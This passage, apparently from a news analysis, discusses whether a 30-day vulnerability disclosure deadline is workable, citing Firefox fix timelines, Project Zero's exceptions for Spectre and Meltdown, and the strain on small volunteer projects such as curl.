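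A 30-day deadline is tight even for a well-run project. The 18 Firefox fixes in Anthropic's test took a median of 19 days to reach users after entering the source code. That would leave 11 days to confirm the bug and write the fix, and no time for users to install it. Mozilla has since doubled the pace of its major releases, which should help.

The case for longer deadlines mostly concerns particular kinds of software. Anthropic will negotiate deadlines for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard, because many organisations have to act before anyone is safe. Project Zero has granted five exceptions in twelve years, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processors. Both accept that a deadline can't make such repairs quick. Silvanovich wants vendors to prepare other protections, such as temporarily disabling the vulnerable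 code, because an attacker may find the bug first whatever the deadline.

Small volunteer projects have no general exemption of this kind. Anthropic offers them free scans and a slower pace of reports, and a maintainer who is making progress can ask for two more weeks. But curl's maintainers refused every vulnerability report in July to get some rest, so they would not have qualified for the extension. With a 30-day deadline, a serious bug that somebody tried to report on July 1 could have become public before any of them had read about it.
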